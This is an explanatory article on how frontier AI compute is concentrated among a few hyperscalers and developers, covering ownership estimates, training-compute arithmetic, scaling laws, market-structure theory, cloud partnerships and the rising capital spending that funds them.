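# Concentration of frontier AI compute, and whether distributed or open compute networks can counter it

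## What frontier training compute is and who holds it

Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI systems. The word can mean the number of arithmetic operations that went into one model, or a stock of chips. Frontier models, the most capable of the day, take so much compute that only a few companies train them, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Most of the chips belong to a partly different set of firms: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Some researchers, start-ups and governments want to counter this concentration by pooling the machines of many separate owners over the internet, or by giving open projects compute that the public or a donor has paid for. Sceptics expect such efforts to stay too small to matter, and some people who work on AI safety would be alarmed if they became large enough.

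### How a model gets its weights

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are fragments a little shorter on average than an English word, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities through many layers of multiplication and addition. The numbers the layers multiply by are called the model's weights, or parameters, and a big model has hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with the file of weights and enough memory can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download that file.

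Pretraining produces the model's weights, which start out random. The developer runs trillions of tokens of text and code through the model in batches. For each batch, the software compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that came next, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. The gradient is the list of these directions. A single step improves the model very little, and a large run can take about a million steps.

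Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model generates many attempts at a task, such as a programming or mathematics problem, and a checking program or a second model scores them. Further gradient steps then make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which separate machines can do without waiting for each other.

Inference, which means running the finished model to answer users, competes with training for the same chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the hardware and money behind AI. Most of the public numbers on who holds compute are its estimates, so a systematic error in its methods would affect much of the debate.

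### Counting the operations in a run

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Engineers estimate the FLOP in a pretraining run with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP that training takes per weight for each token. The forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass adds 4 more, 2 to carry the error to the layer below and 2 to find the weight's gradient.

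Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was pretrained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly twice the size of the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) records that Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can do roughly 990 trillion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, but real runs get perhaps 40% of that. At that level, 16,000 chips deliver about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so the run would take about 70 days.

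The rule is only approximate, partly because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so only those active weights count. The rule also fits reinforcement learning badly, because generating an attempt requires only the forward calculation, which takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token.

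The largest training run with a public estimate in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI put at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, thirteen times the Llama figure. By the arithmetic above, it would occupy 200,000 H100s for a little over ten weeks. Larger runs may well exist, because the leading developers publish little about the size of their recent models. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other laboratories. A group with enough compute to match one frontier run would therefore still lack the compute for the experiments that showed how to do it.

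### Why the chips must exchange data

No single chip can hold a model of this size. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training also has to store the gradient and several running averages for every weight, which brings the total to several terabytes. Engineers therefore split the model across many chips. They may divide each layer among neighbouring chips, which must combine their partial results in every layer, many times within one step. They may also assign consecutive blocks of layers to different groups of chips, with each group passing its results to the next.

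To finish in months rather than decades, they then run many copies of the whole arrangement side by side on different text. Each copy computes its own gradient. The copies have to average these gradients before changing any weights, or they would become different models. The gradient contains one number for every weight, so for the Llama model it is another 810 gigabytes. A step in the later part of that run covered about 16 million tokens and, at the speed worked out above, lasted about six seconds. The exchange has to fit into that time, or thousands of expensive chips sit idle. Data centres manage this with links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second to each chip. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would need 18 hours to send a single gradient.

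Training can be spread beyond a single building in two ways, which writers often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation trains one model across several sites that it owns or rents. (Engineers also use the term for any job on more than one chip.) The organisation can lease fast fibre between the sites, install the same hardware at each, and trust every machine. In decentralised training, many independent owners train one model together over the internet. Each participant's machine or group of machines is a node, and nodes may be slow, differ from one another, drop out, or be run dishonestly. A network is permissionless if anyone who follows its protocol can join without approval. Training across two of a company's own campuses shows that distance can be overcome, but evidence that strangers can train a model together has to come from decentralised training.

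### A common unit for different chips

A new chip may do several times the work of an old one, so Epoch AI (2026) converts every stock of hardware into H100-equivalents instead of counting chips. It divides a chip's theoretical peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion, then multiplies by the number of chips. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and one Amazon Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one. For chips that cannot work in 8-bit precision, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed.

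H100-equivalents compare chips by peak speed, which ignores memory, networking and the maturity of the software. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, and less accurate for inference, which is often limited by memory. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index of how many requests the world's chips could serve at once in the long, many-step tasks that AI agents carry out. Capacity grew 4.6-fold on that index in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6-fold in 8-bit operations. Nvidia's Blackwell generation made up about 73% of inference capacity but only 50% of peak compute, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). However, one of the newest Nvidia systems reached only about half of the throughput the index predicted when Epoch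 AI checked the index with a real model, Kimi K3. H100-equivalents are the better of the two measures for an argument about who can train large models.

### The layers of the industry

Several companies are involved in making an AI chip. Designers such as Nvidia and AMD design the circuit and send the files to a separate factory, or fab, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. For AI chips, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) nearly always owns that fab. The fast memory beside the processor depends on the South Korean makers SK Hynix and Samsung, according to La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos*, a report on Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. Concentration at this layer is close to total, and it constrains everyone, including decentralised networks, whose chips come from the same fabs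 as OpenAI's.

Companies in the next layer buy the chips and house them. The largest owners of data centres are called hyperscalers, a term Epoch AI's counts apply to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. All except Meta run major cloud businesses that rent machines to other companies. There are also smaller cloud firms, many of which specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Together AI. ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026) reports figures from the market researcher Synergy showing that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 61% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, while the smaller firms were growing fast at the expense of the established ones. The 61% covers every kind of cloud service, including websites and databases, so it is poor evidence about AI compute in particular.

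The last layer is frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Some companies operate in several layers. Google designs its own chips, owns data centres, rents them out and trains frontier models in its DeepMind division. SpaceX, which absorbed the developer xAI and now calls it SpaceXAI, owns most of the chips its models run on and has begun renting some of them to competitors.

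### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, or some five million H100-equivalents, most of it in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, a falling share and less than any of the top American hyperscalers. Everyone else owned a little under a quarter.

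These shares are based on chip vendors' revenue, company disclosures and market analysts' work. Epoch AI (2026) assigns all TPUs in the period to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all of Huawei's chips to China as a bloc. It divides AMD's chips among buyers by extending estimates from 2024. Epoch AI acknowledges that it uses "owner" loosely, because outside investors hold part of some data centres. It also counts a chip once the vendor books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on.

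The Chinese figure omits smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald and Fist, whose work Epoch AI cites, estimate that more than 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. A later item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illicitly through Malaysia. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to close the gap with the hyperscalers. The omission of rented compute seems harder to dismiss, because developers can train models on chips they don't own. The 5% is therefore decent evidence of how much compute Chinese firms own, but weaker evidence of what they can train.

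More than 70% of AI compute is in the United States, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). This share is based on where the machines are, which affects which government can regulate or requisition them. It differs from the 71% figure, which is a share by company, wherever the company has built.

The hyperscalers' 71% share lets five companies decide who may rent most of the world's AI chips, and on what terms. This does not mean that all five lead in making models. Oracle mainly rents its chips out, and Epoch AI judges that the laboratories inside Microsoft and Amazon appear to be well behind those of Google and Meta.

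### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use. OpenAI has rented chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, so a table of chip owners lists their chips under those providers' names. Such a table also overstates the compute available to the AI laboratories at Google and Meta, which don't use much of their parent companies' fleets. Google rents out a large part of its chips, and Meta uses many of its own to choose the posts and advertisements on its social networks.

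In September 2026, Epoch AI published separate estimates of the compute five developers had available for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
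| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The rows differ in quality. OpenAI's is relatively reliable because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted that capacity into chips by assuming that OpenAI's mix of chips matched Nvidia's sales in each period. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025, gave 1.64 million, close to the first result.

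The published estimate of Anthropic's compute starts from a guess by OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. The mismatch could be due to cheaper chips, a surge of new capacity late in the year, or a mistake in the memo. An independent check is consistent with the estimate. A single campus in Indiana, which Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic rented many other chips.

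To estimate DeepMind's compute, Epoch AI starts with the approximately 5 million H100-equivalents Google owned, assumes 69% were running, and assigns 46% of those to DeepMind. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, but Epoch AI acknowledges in its documentation that how much of each half counts as DeepMind's is largely guesswork. It calculates Meta's figure the same way, assigning 52% of running compute to the laboratory and adding a small amount for rented machines. SpaceXAI's main sites are well documented, though Epoch AI's methodology page gives a median of 635,000 and the announcement gives 615,000.

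The ranges are so wide that the order at the top is uncertain, and DeepMind could have had more compute than OpenAI. The table also has no Chinese developers, because Epoch AI began with the American companies it knew best. It therefore shows the share held by the world's five best-equipped developers only if Epoch AI is right in believing that these are the five.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded in May, before the table existed, that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year. If chips take one quarter to install, 16 million were running, and if they take two, 12 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI accounted for 20% to 30% of the running total, and Google's and Meta's labs for roughly another 15%.

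The medians in the September table add up to 6.1 million. That is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million, so "less than half" seems to be wrong if installation is slow. However, slow installation would also shrink the working fleets of Google and Meta, which would lower the estimates for their laboratories and bring the share back to around half. The share is therefore probably less than half, but not by a wide margin. The rest of the world's chips run recommendation systems and open-weight models, generate images and video, and serve second-tier developers.

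Anyone who claims that frontier developers have already cornered the world's AI compute will find no support in these numbers. A narrower claim does much better. Each of the five had at least half a million H100-equivalents under one management, enough to run several jobs of the Llama 3.1 class at once and still serve customers. The unused half of the world's compute is no reserve for a rival, either, since most of it has owners who are busy with it. (How much really lies idle is a separate matter.)

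The size of a single training run depends on how many chips are located close together. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since xAI opened its Colossus 1 site in 2024 with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. By mid-2026 the Indiana campus had about 700,000, at a capital cost of about $35 billion. The gap with China is wider by this measure than the ownership shares alone suggest. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest.

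### Where the new capacity is going

All these shares are for the end of 2025, and they can go out of date within a year because the stock of computing power is growing so fast. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of TPUs, more than the median estimate for OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier.

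Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a more recent estimate in the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 30% of the capacity added in 2026, and he expected 40% to 50% in 2027 based on contracts already signed. Epoch AI estimated that the two companies accounted for 15% to 20% of all running compute at the end of 2025, so if Patel is right, their share of the total is rising.

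Patel gave his figure in conversation, and his other numbers fall slightly short of it. By his estimates, OpenAI goes from 2 gigawatts to more than 5 during the year, Anthropic goes from somewhat less than 2 to more than 5, and the world adds about 30. The two companies would then account for something over 20% of the added capacity, and would need to add 9 gigawatts between them to reach 30%. Patel also counts chips by end customer, so he assigns chips to Anthropic when Amazon uses them to run Anthropic's models for Amazon's own cloud clients. A share of gigawatts differs from a share of operations, because he reckons the newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation.

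Spending data show the same trend. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion for all of 2025. Part of that money goes to a competitor, SpaceX, from which Anthropic has rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 since May for $1.25 billion a month. Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 SpaceX chips starting in October. A count by owner would still list these chips under SpaceX, even though SpaceXAI can no longer train on them.

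Cloud providers and the AI developers that rent their chips depend on each other. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, cited in Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?*, estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied about 45% of Google Cloud Platform's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 25% of Microsoft Azure's, but only 6% of Amazon's cloud revenue. Google cannot easily drop two customers that supply nearly half of its cloud revenue. An open project that wants to rent a few thousand chips from Google has no such leverage.

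## Why scaling favours a few well-funded developers

Developers pay for compute on this scale because more of it has reliably produced better models. The improvement follows a formula that researchers can fit on small, cheap runs and use to plan expensive ones. Spending has concentrated at a few AI companies even though returns under that formula diminish steeply, which in many industries helps smaller firms keep up with larger ones. This concentration has more to do with how companies sell models than with how models learn.

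### What ten times the compute buys

Developers measure a language model's error in pretraining by its loss. They take the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a text, then average the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A lower loss is better, but no model can reach zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted one equation to their final losses:

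L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss a perfect model would still have, because text is unpredictable. The N term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the D term is the extra loss from limited training data. Together they make up the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can remove. The 2022 estimates were 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b.

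A developer with a budget of C FLOP has to divide it between size and training, since C ≈ 6ND. Replacing D by C/(6N) leaves the reducible loss as a function of N alone, and setting its derivative to zero gives the best division:

a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b

The two kinds of extra loss therefore stay in a fixed ratio, however large the budget. Combining this condition with C = 6ND shows that the best N grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)). Substituting either one back into its own term gives the result that matters for spending:

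reducible loss ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

With the 2022 exponents, ab/(a+b) is 0.154, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30% (10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70).

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 data points from the colours of a published chart and found that the 2022 Chinchilla equation fitted them badly. Rounding explained part of the error. The rest arose because the fitting software stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. With the corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about 34%.

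The corrected equation shows how fast the returns diminish. DeepMind's Gopher model took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2021. The best possible model for that budget has a loss of about 1.97, of which further scaling could remove at most 0.16. A tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.053, the next by 0.035, and the one after that by 0.023. The first increase raises the typical probability that the model gives to the right token from 13.9% to 14.6%.

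Spending ten times the money for that small change in the average may still be worthwhile, because many tokens are easy to predict and the average can hide a large change on the hard ones, such as the next step of a proof. Hoffmann's team tested whether their equation was useful in practice by using Gopher's budget to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on about four times as much text. Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

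A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has a reducible loss about 50% higher than the leader's, and the ratio is the same at every scale. The follower can close that gap only with better methods or ten times as much compute.

The formula is less dependable far from the runs used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that its predictions get worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs widens, and the Llama 3.1 run used 66 times as much compute as Gopher's. The formula also covers only pretraining. Its general pattern of steady gains at rising cost is more reliable than its predictions to the second decimal place.

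### A fixed cost and a billion users

Dividing OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025 by the average number of chips it probably rented that year gives roughly $2 per H100-equivalent per hour. At that price, the compute for the Llama 3.1 training run would cost a little over $50 million, and a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $700 million. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites one estimate of $130 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 and another that spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled each year.

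The developer pays this cost once, before it knows what the model will earn. Serving each additional customer costs very little by comparison. OpenAI has around a billion users, so a $700 million training run costs it 70 cents per user, while a developer with a million users would have to recover $700 from each. The same model can draft letters, check code and plan holidays, and adapting it to a new trade costs far less than pretraining another one. Korinek and Vipra call these economies of scale and of scope, and regard both as very large for AI models.

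A low cost per user matters more because customers are often dissatisfied with last year's model for demanding work. A company whose engineers spend hours correcting a cheap model's code can lose more in salaries than it saves on the model. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent monthly sales scaled up to a year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while Epoch AI saw explosive demand for coding and agents.

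A developer that is a few months behind can lose much of the market. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. Many of those open-weight models come from China, yet China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The delay probably explains only part of this revenue gap, since anyone can host an open-weight model and sell access to it without paying the developer.

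Revenue then pays for the next round of compute. Lenders and investors advance more money against expected revenue, so a developer can buy compute well ahead of its sales. Korinek and Vipra note that companies also use access to compute to recruit skilled researchers, who prefer employers with enough chips for ambitious work.

A developer trying to catch up has to pay for much more than one training run. Half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to research and training, which cost about $8 billion based on its reported cloud bill. That would pay for more than ten training runs of Grok 4's size, but experiments probably took most of it. Developers now also use compute to run AI that helps with the research. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that a lead could widen by itself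 if better models speed up the work on their successors and further progress doesn't become harder too quickly.

### Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs

In some markets, companies compete by spending on quality. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton, 1991) uses a theory of such markets to explain why some industries stay concentrated however large they grow. A sunk cost is one that a company cannot recover by leaving the market. *The Biotechnology Sector* (Sheldon, 2008), a paper on genetically modified crops, sets out the theory's mathematics.

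In the simplest case, every entrant pays the same fixed sum s, for instance to build a factory of the smallest efficient size. Customers spend M in total, and n identical companies choose how much to produce. Under the model's assumptions, each earns M/n² before subtracting the entry cost. Companies keep entering until that profit just covers s, so n = √(M/s), and the industry becomes less concentrated as the market grows. With an entry cost of $1 billion, a $100 billion market has room for ten companies and a $400 billion market has room for twenty.

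Sutton's main case lets each company choose its quality, u, and pay for it in advance. The sunk cost becomes

F = s + (k/g)(u^g − 1)

where k sets the price of research and g, which is greater than 1, sets how fast returns diminish. Doubling u eventually multiplies the cost by 2^g. Since a customer will pay twice as much for twice the quality, a company that outspends its rivals takes customers from all of them, and they have to respond. When no company gains by spending more or less, the number of companies satisfies

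n + 1/n − 2 = (g/2) × [1 − (s − k/g)/F]

As the market grows, spending per company grows without limit and the bracketed term approaches 1. The number of companies then approaches a value that depends only on g. This value is 2.6 for g = 2, 3.7 for g = 4, and still below seven for g = 10. Each company's profit must still cover its cost, so F = M/n². With n fixed, a market four times as large makes each company spend four times as much and adds no new companies. Sutton called such costs endogenous because competition inside the market sets them.

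Under this equation, steeper diminishing returns (a higher g) leave room for more companies, but even if doubling quality costs a thousand times as much, the market supports only six or seven. We can estimate g from the scaling law if we assume that customers value a model in inverse proportion to its reducible loss. Halving that loss takes about 50 times the compute, which makes g about 5.6 and leaves room for four or five developers. That is close to the present number of frontier developers, but the match may well be luck, because nobody has shown that customers value models this way.

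Recent history gives a rougher test. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023. By May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone had annualised revenue of more than $70 billion. Under the factory model, where entry costs are fixed, a market over twenty times as large should have room for more than four times as many companies. OpenAI had a clear lead in 2023, and by November 2024 four American developers were so close that users preferred the first-ranked model to the fourth only 58% of the time. The leading group is about the same size two years later, but its members' spending has multiplied. That is much closer to Sutton's prediction than to the factory model, though three years of one industry is a small sample. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) compared many industries and found support for most of the theory's predictions.

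The theory fits AI less well in assuming that a company keeps the benefit of its own research. Senyuta and Zigic show that when enough knowledge leaks to competitors, the market no longer has a minimum level of concentration. AI research leaks through published papers, staff who change employers, and open-weight models. The leading laboratories have published less since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, which slows the leaks but does not stop them.

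Chips are also less of a sunk cost than research. xAI built Colossus 1 to train its own models, and its new owner, SpaceX, now rents it to Anthropic. A developer that gives up can recover some of what it spent on hardware, but none of what it spent training a model that no longer sells. And the theory describes a settled market in which each company covers its costs. AI developers are still losing money, so investment may be supporting more of them than revenue from customers would.

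In Sheldon's more general version of the theory, outspending competitors is profitable only if progress along one line of research wins customers from products based on other lines. Where the lines are separate and the products are poor substitutes, many small companies can coexist even when research spending is high. The language model market seems to favour concentration, since one general model competes in programming, law and customer service at once. Models for biology or robotics may leave more room for specialists.

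### Competition among developers and their ties to the clouds

Economists and lawyers disagree about how far this process will go. According to Korinek and Vipra, rising costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. This pushes the market towards a natural monopoly, which one company can serve more cheaply than several. But better models enlarge the market, which makes room for more developers. Korinek and Vipra considered it unclear which effect would be stronger. They also thought network effects were weaker than on social media, because one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins.

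In 2024 Korinek and Vipra saw fierce competition, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models. They took xAI's rise to the top three within 17 months of its founding as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. Such prices, however, leave nothing towards the fixed cost. Korinek and Vipra compare this to the early years of digital platforms, when many companies accepted losses in the hope of being among the few survivors.

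In *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are less worried about market concentration. They argue that developers now compete to build the best virtual environments in which models learn by doing, rather than to collect the most data. They also defend a moderate amount of market power, because the prospect of profit encourages investment in innovation, and warn that breaking it up could raise prices and lower quality in the long run. Their case is strongest against the idea that one company must win. It is compatible with Sutton's result, in which a few companies keep spending heavily to compete with each other.

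Competition authorities have worried most about the ties between developers and the cloud companies that supply them. Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024 and was its exclusive cloud provider, while Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic. A cloud company with such ties might favour its own models or make it costly for its partner to leave. Korinek and Vipra add that integration can help customers, because it removes one layer of profit margins and protects companies that invest in equipment suited to a single partner.

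The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into these partnerships in January 2024. A year later, its staff reported that the deals gave the cloud companies rights to a share of revenue and some rights of consultation, control or exclusivity, and required the developers to spend much of the investment on their partners' clouds. The staff said the deals could reduce rivals' access to compute and make it harder for developers to switch clouds, but did not find that anyone had broken the law. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had identified similar risks. It later decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation.

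European authorities also listed compute, cloud services, data and distribution as points where a large company could shut out rivals or lock in customers, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The OECD observed in 2026 that developers had repeatedly overtaken one another and prices had fallen, but it expected the risks to competition to grow because so few companies control the inputs.

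AI developers have not become as dependent on single cloud providers as was feared. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026, and Anthropic added CoreWeave that April. But only developers that can sign contracts worth billions have this choice. Large companies have in effect absorbed some of the smaller ones. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspect that the rising cost of frontier models was an important reason for these deals.

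Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, considered several scenarios for these alliances, including one where models keep improving with more compute and training capacity gives lasting advantages. They thought this scenario increasingly implausible because capabilities seemed to be levelling off. Capabilities have kept rising since, so the scenario deserves more weight than they gave it.

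### The spending race

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment (capital expenditure, or capex) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They have raised their full-year spending plans since January.

| Company | 2026 capex plan in January | 2026 capex plan in October |
|---|---|---|
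| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Some of this money goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and some pays for capacity that will open years later. A one-gigawatt data centre, with about half the power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

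The developers' own compute bills have grown faster than the hyperscalers' capex. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, less than a twentieth of its bill for the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's bill has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put its 2026 compute bill at $50 billion in court testimony. In April, Anthropic signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts of computing capacity.

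Epoch AI reported in June that demand for tokens from AI models was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing three- to fourfold. The hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% during the year, probably because of OpenAI's and Anthropic's purchases. A shortage favours buyers with large revenues and long contracts. A university or open project that rents by the month has to pay the higher price or wait.

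To show where this could lead, Epoch AI imagines two leading developers with 20% of the world's AI compute between them. Their compute quadruples each year while the world's stock triples, so their share grows by a third annually:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share reaches 27% after one year, 36% after two and 47% after three. It doubles in about 2.4 years (ln 2 / ln(4/3)), which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5, and passes 80% just before the end of the fifth year. The formula exceeds 100% during the sixth year, so at least one of the growth rates has to change before then.

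Both rates match recent history. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and the world's stock tripled in 2025. But the result depends heavily on the small difference between the two rates. If the two leaders grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, their share would take four and a half years to double. The 20% starting point is also at the top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI calls the calculation naïve. Still, it shows that a modest difference in growth, kept up for a few years, could leave these two companies with most of the world's compute.

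### What could stop the race

A developer can grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of existing production. Once the leaders use most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as the industry does. Epoch AI calculates that growing fourfold a year from that point would require worldwide AI capex to more than double annually, even with better chips. This spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and could keep growing that fast only if AI greatly accelerated the whole economy. Epoch AI expects progress to continue even if spending stops growing, because a constant budget still adds chips every year and chips keep improving.

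Production limits are already causing delays. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity. The fast memory beside the processor made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components by May 2026, up from 52% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Slower chip production would hold back the leaders' growth but would not free any chips for others, because the hyperscalers and developers have already contracted for much of the coming supply.

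The largest hyperscalers may run short of money before they run short of chips. The top five were on course to spend more on capex than their operating cash flow by the third quarter of 2026, and they have borrowed to cover the difference. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the five issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year. It also cites a Bank of America forecast of $1.16 trillion of capex in 2027, which would leave the hyperscalers with negative cash flow of about $163 billion.

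Some hyperscalers can afford this spending more easily than others. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reported that Moody's, a credit rating agency, warned in July that the spending could weaken the credit of six large companies with about $460 billion of combined direct debt. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft still had very strong balance sheets, but S&P, another rating agency, had just downgraded Oracle, one of OpenAI's main suppliers, to one step above junk.

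Developers have weaker finances than their suppliers. Anthropic's optimistic projection for 2025 was a loss of $5.2 billion on $4.5 billion of revenue, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, The Next Web reported, so it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that investors were showing less interest in OpenAI's shares because of its spending on compute.

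Then AI shares fell. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than 12% in the first trading session after its third-quarter results. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record. Reuters said investors were worried about the financing of AI and the returns on it. If the fall lasts, companies that issue shares or bonds to pay for chips will find it more expensive to raise money either way.

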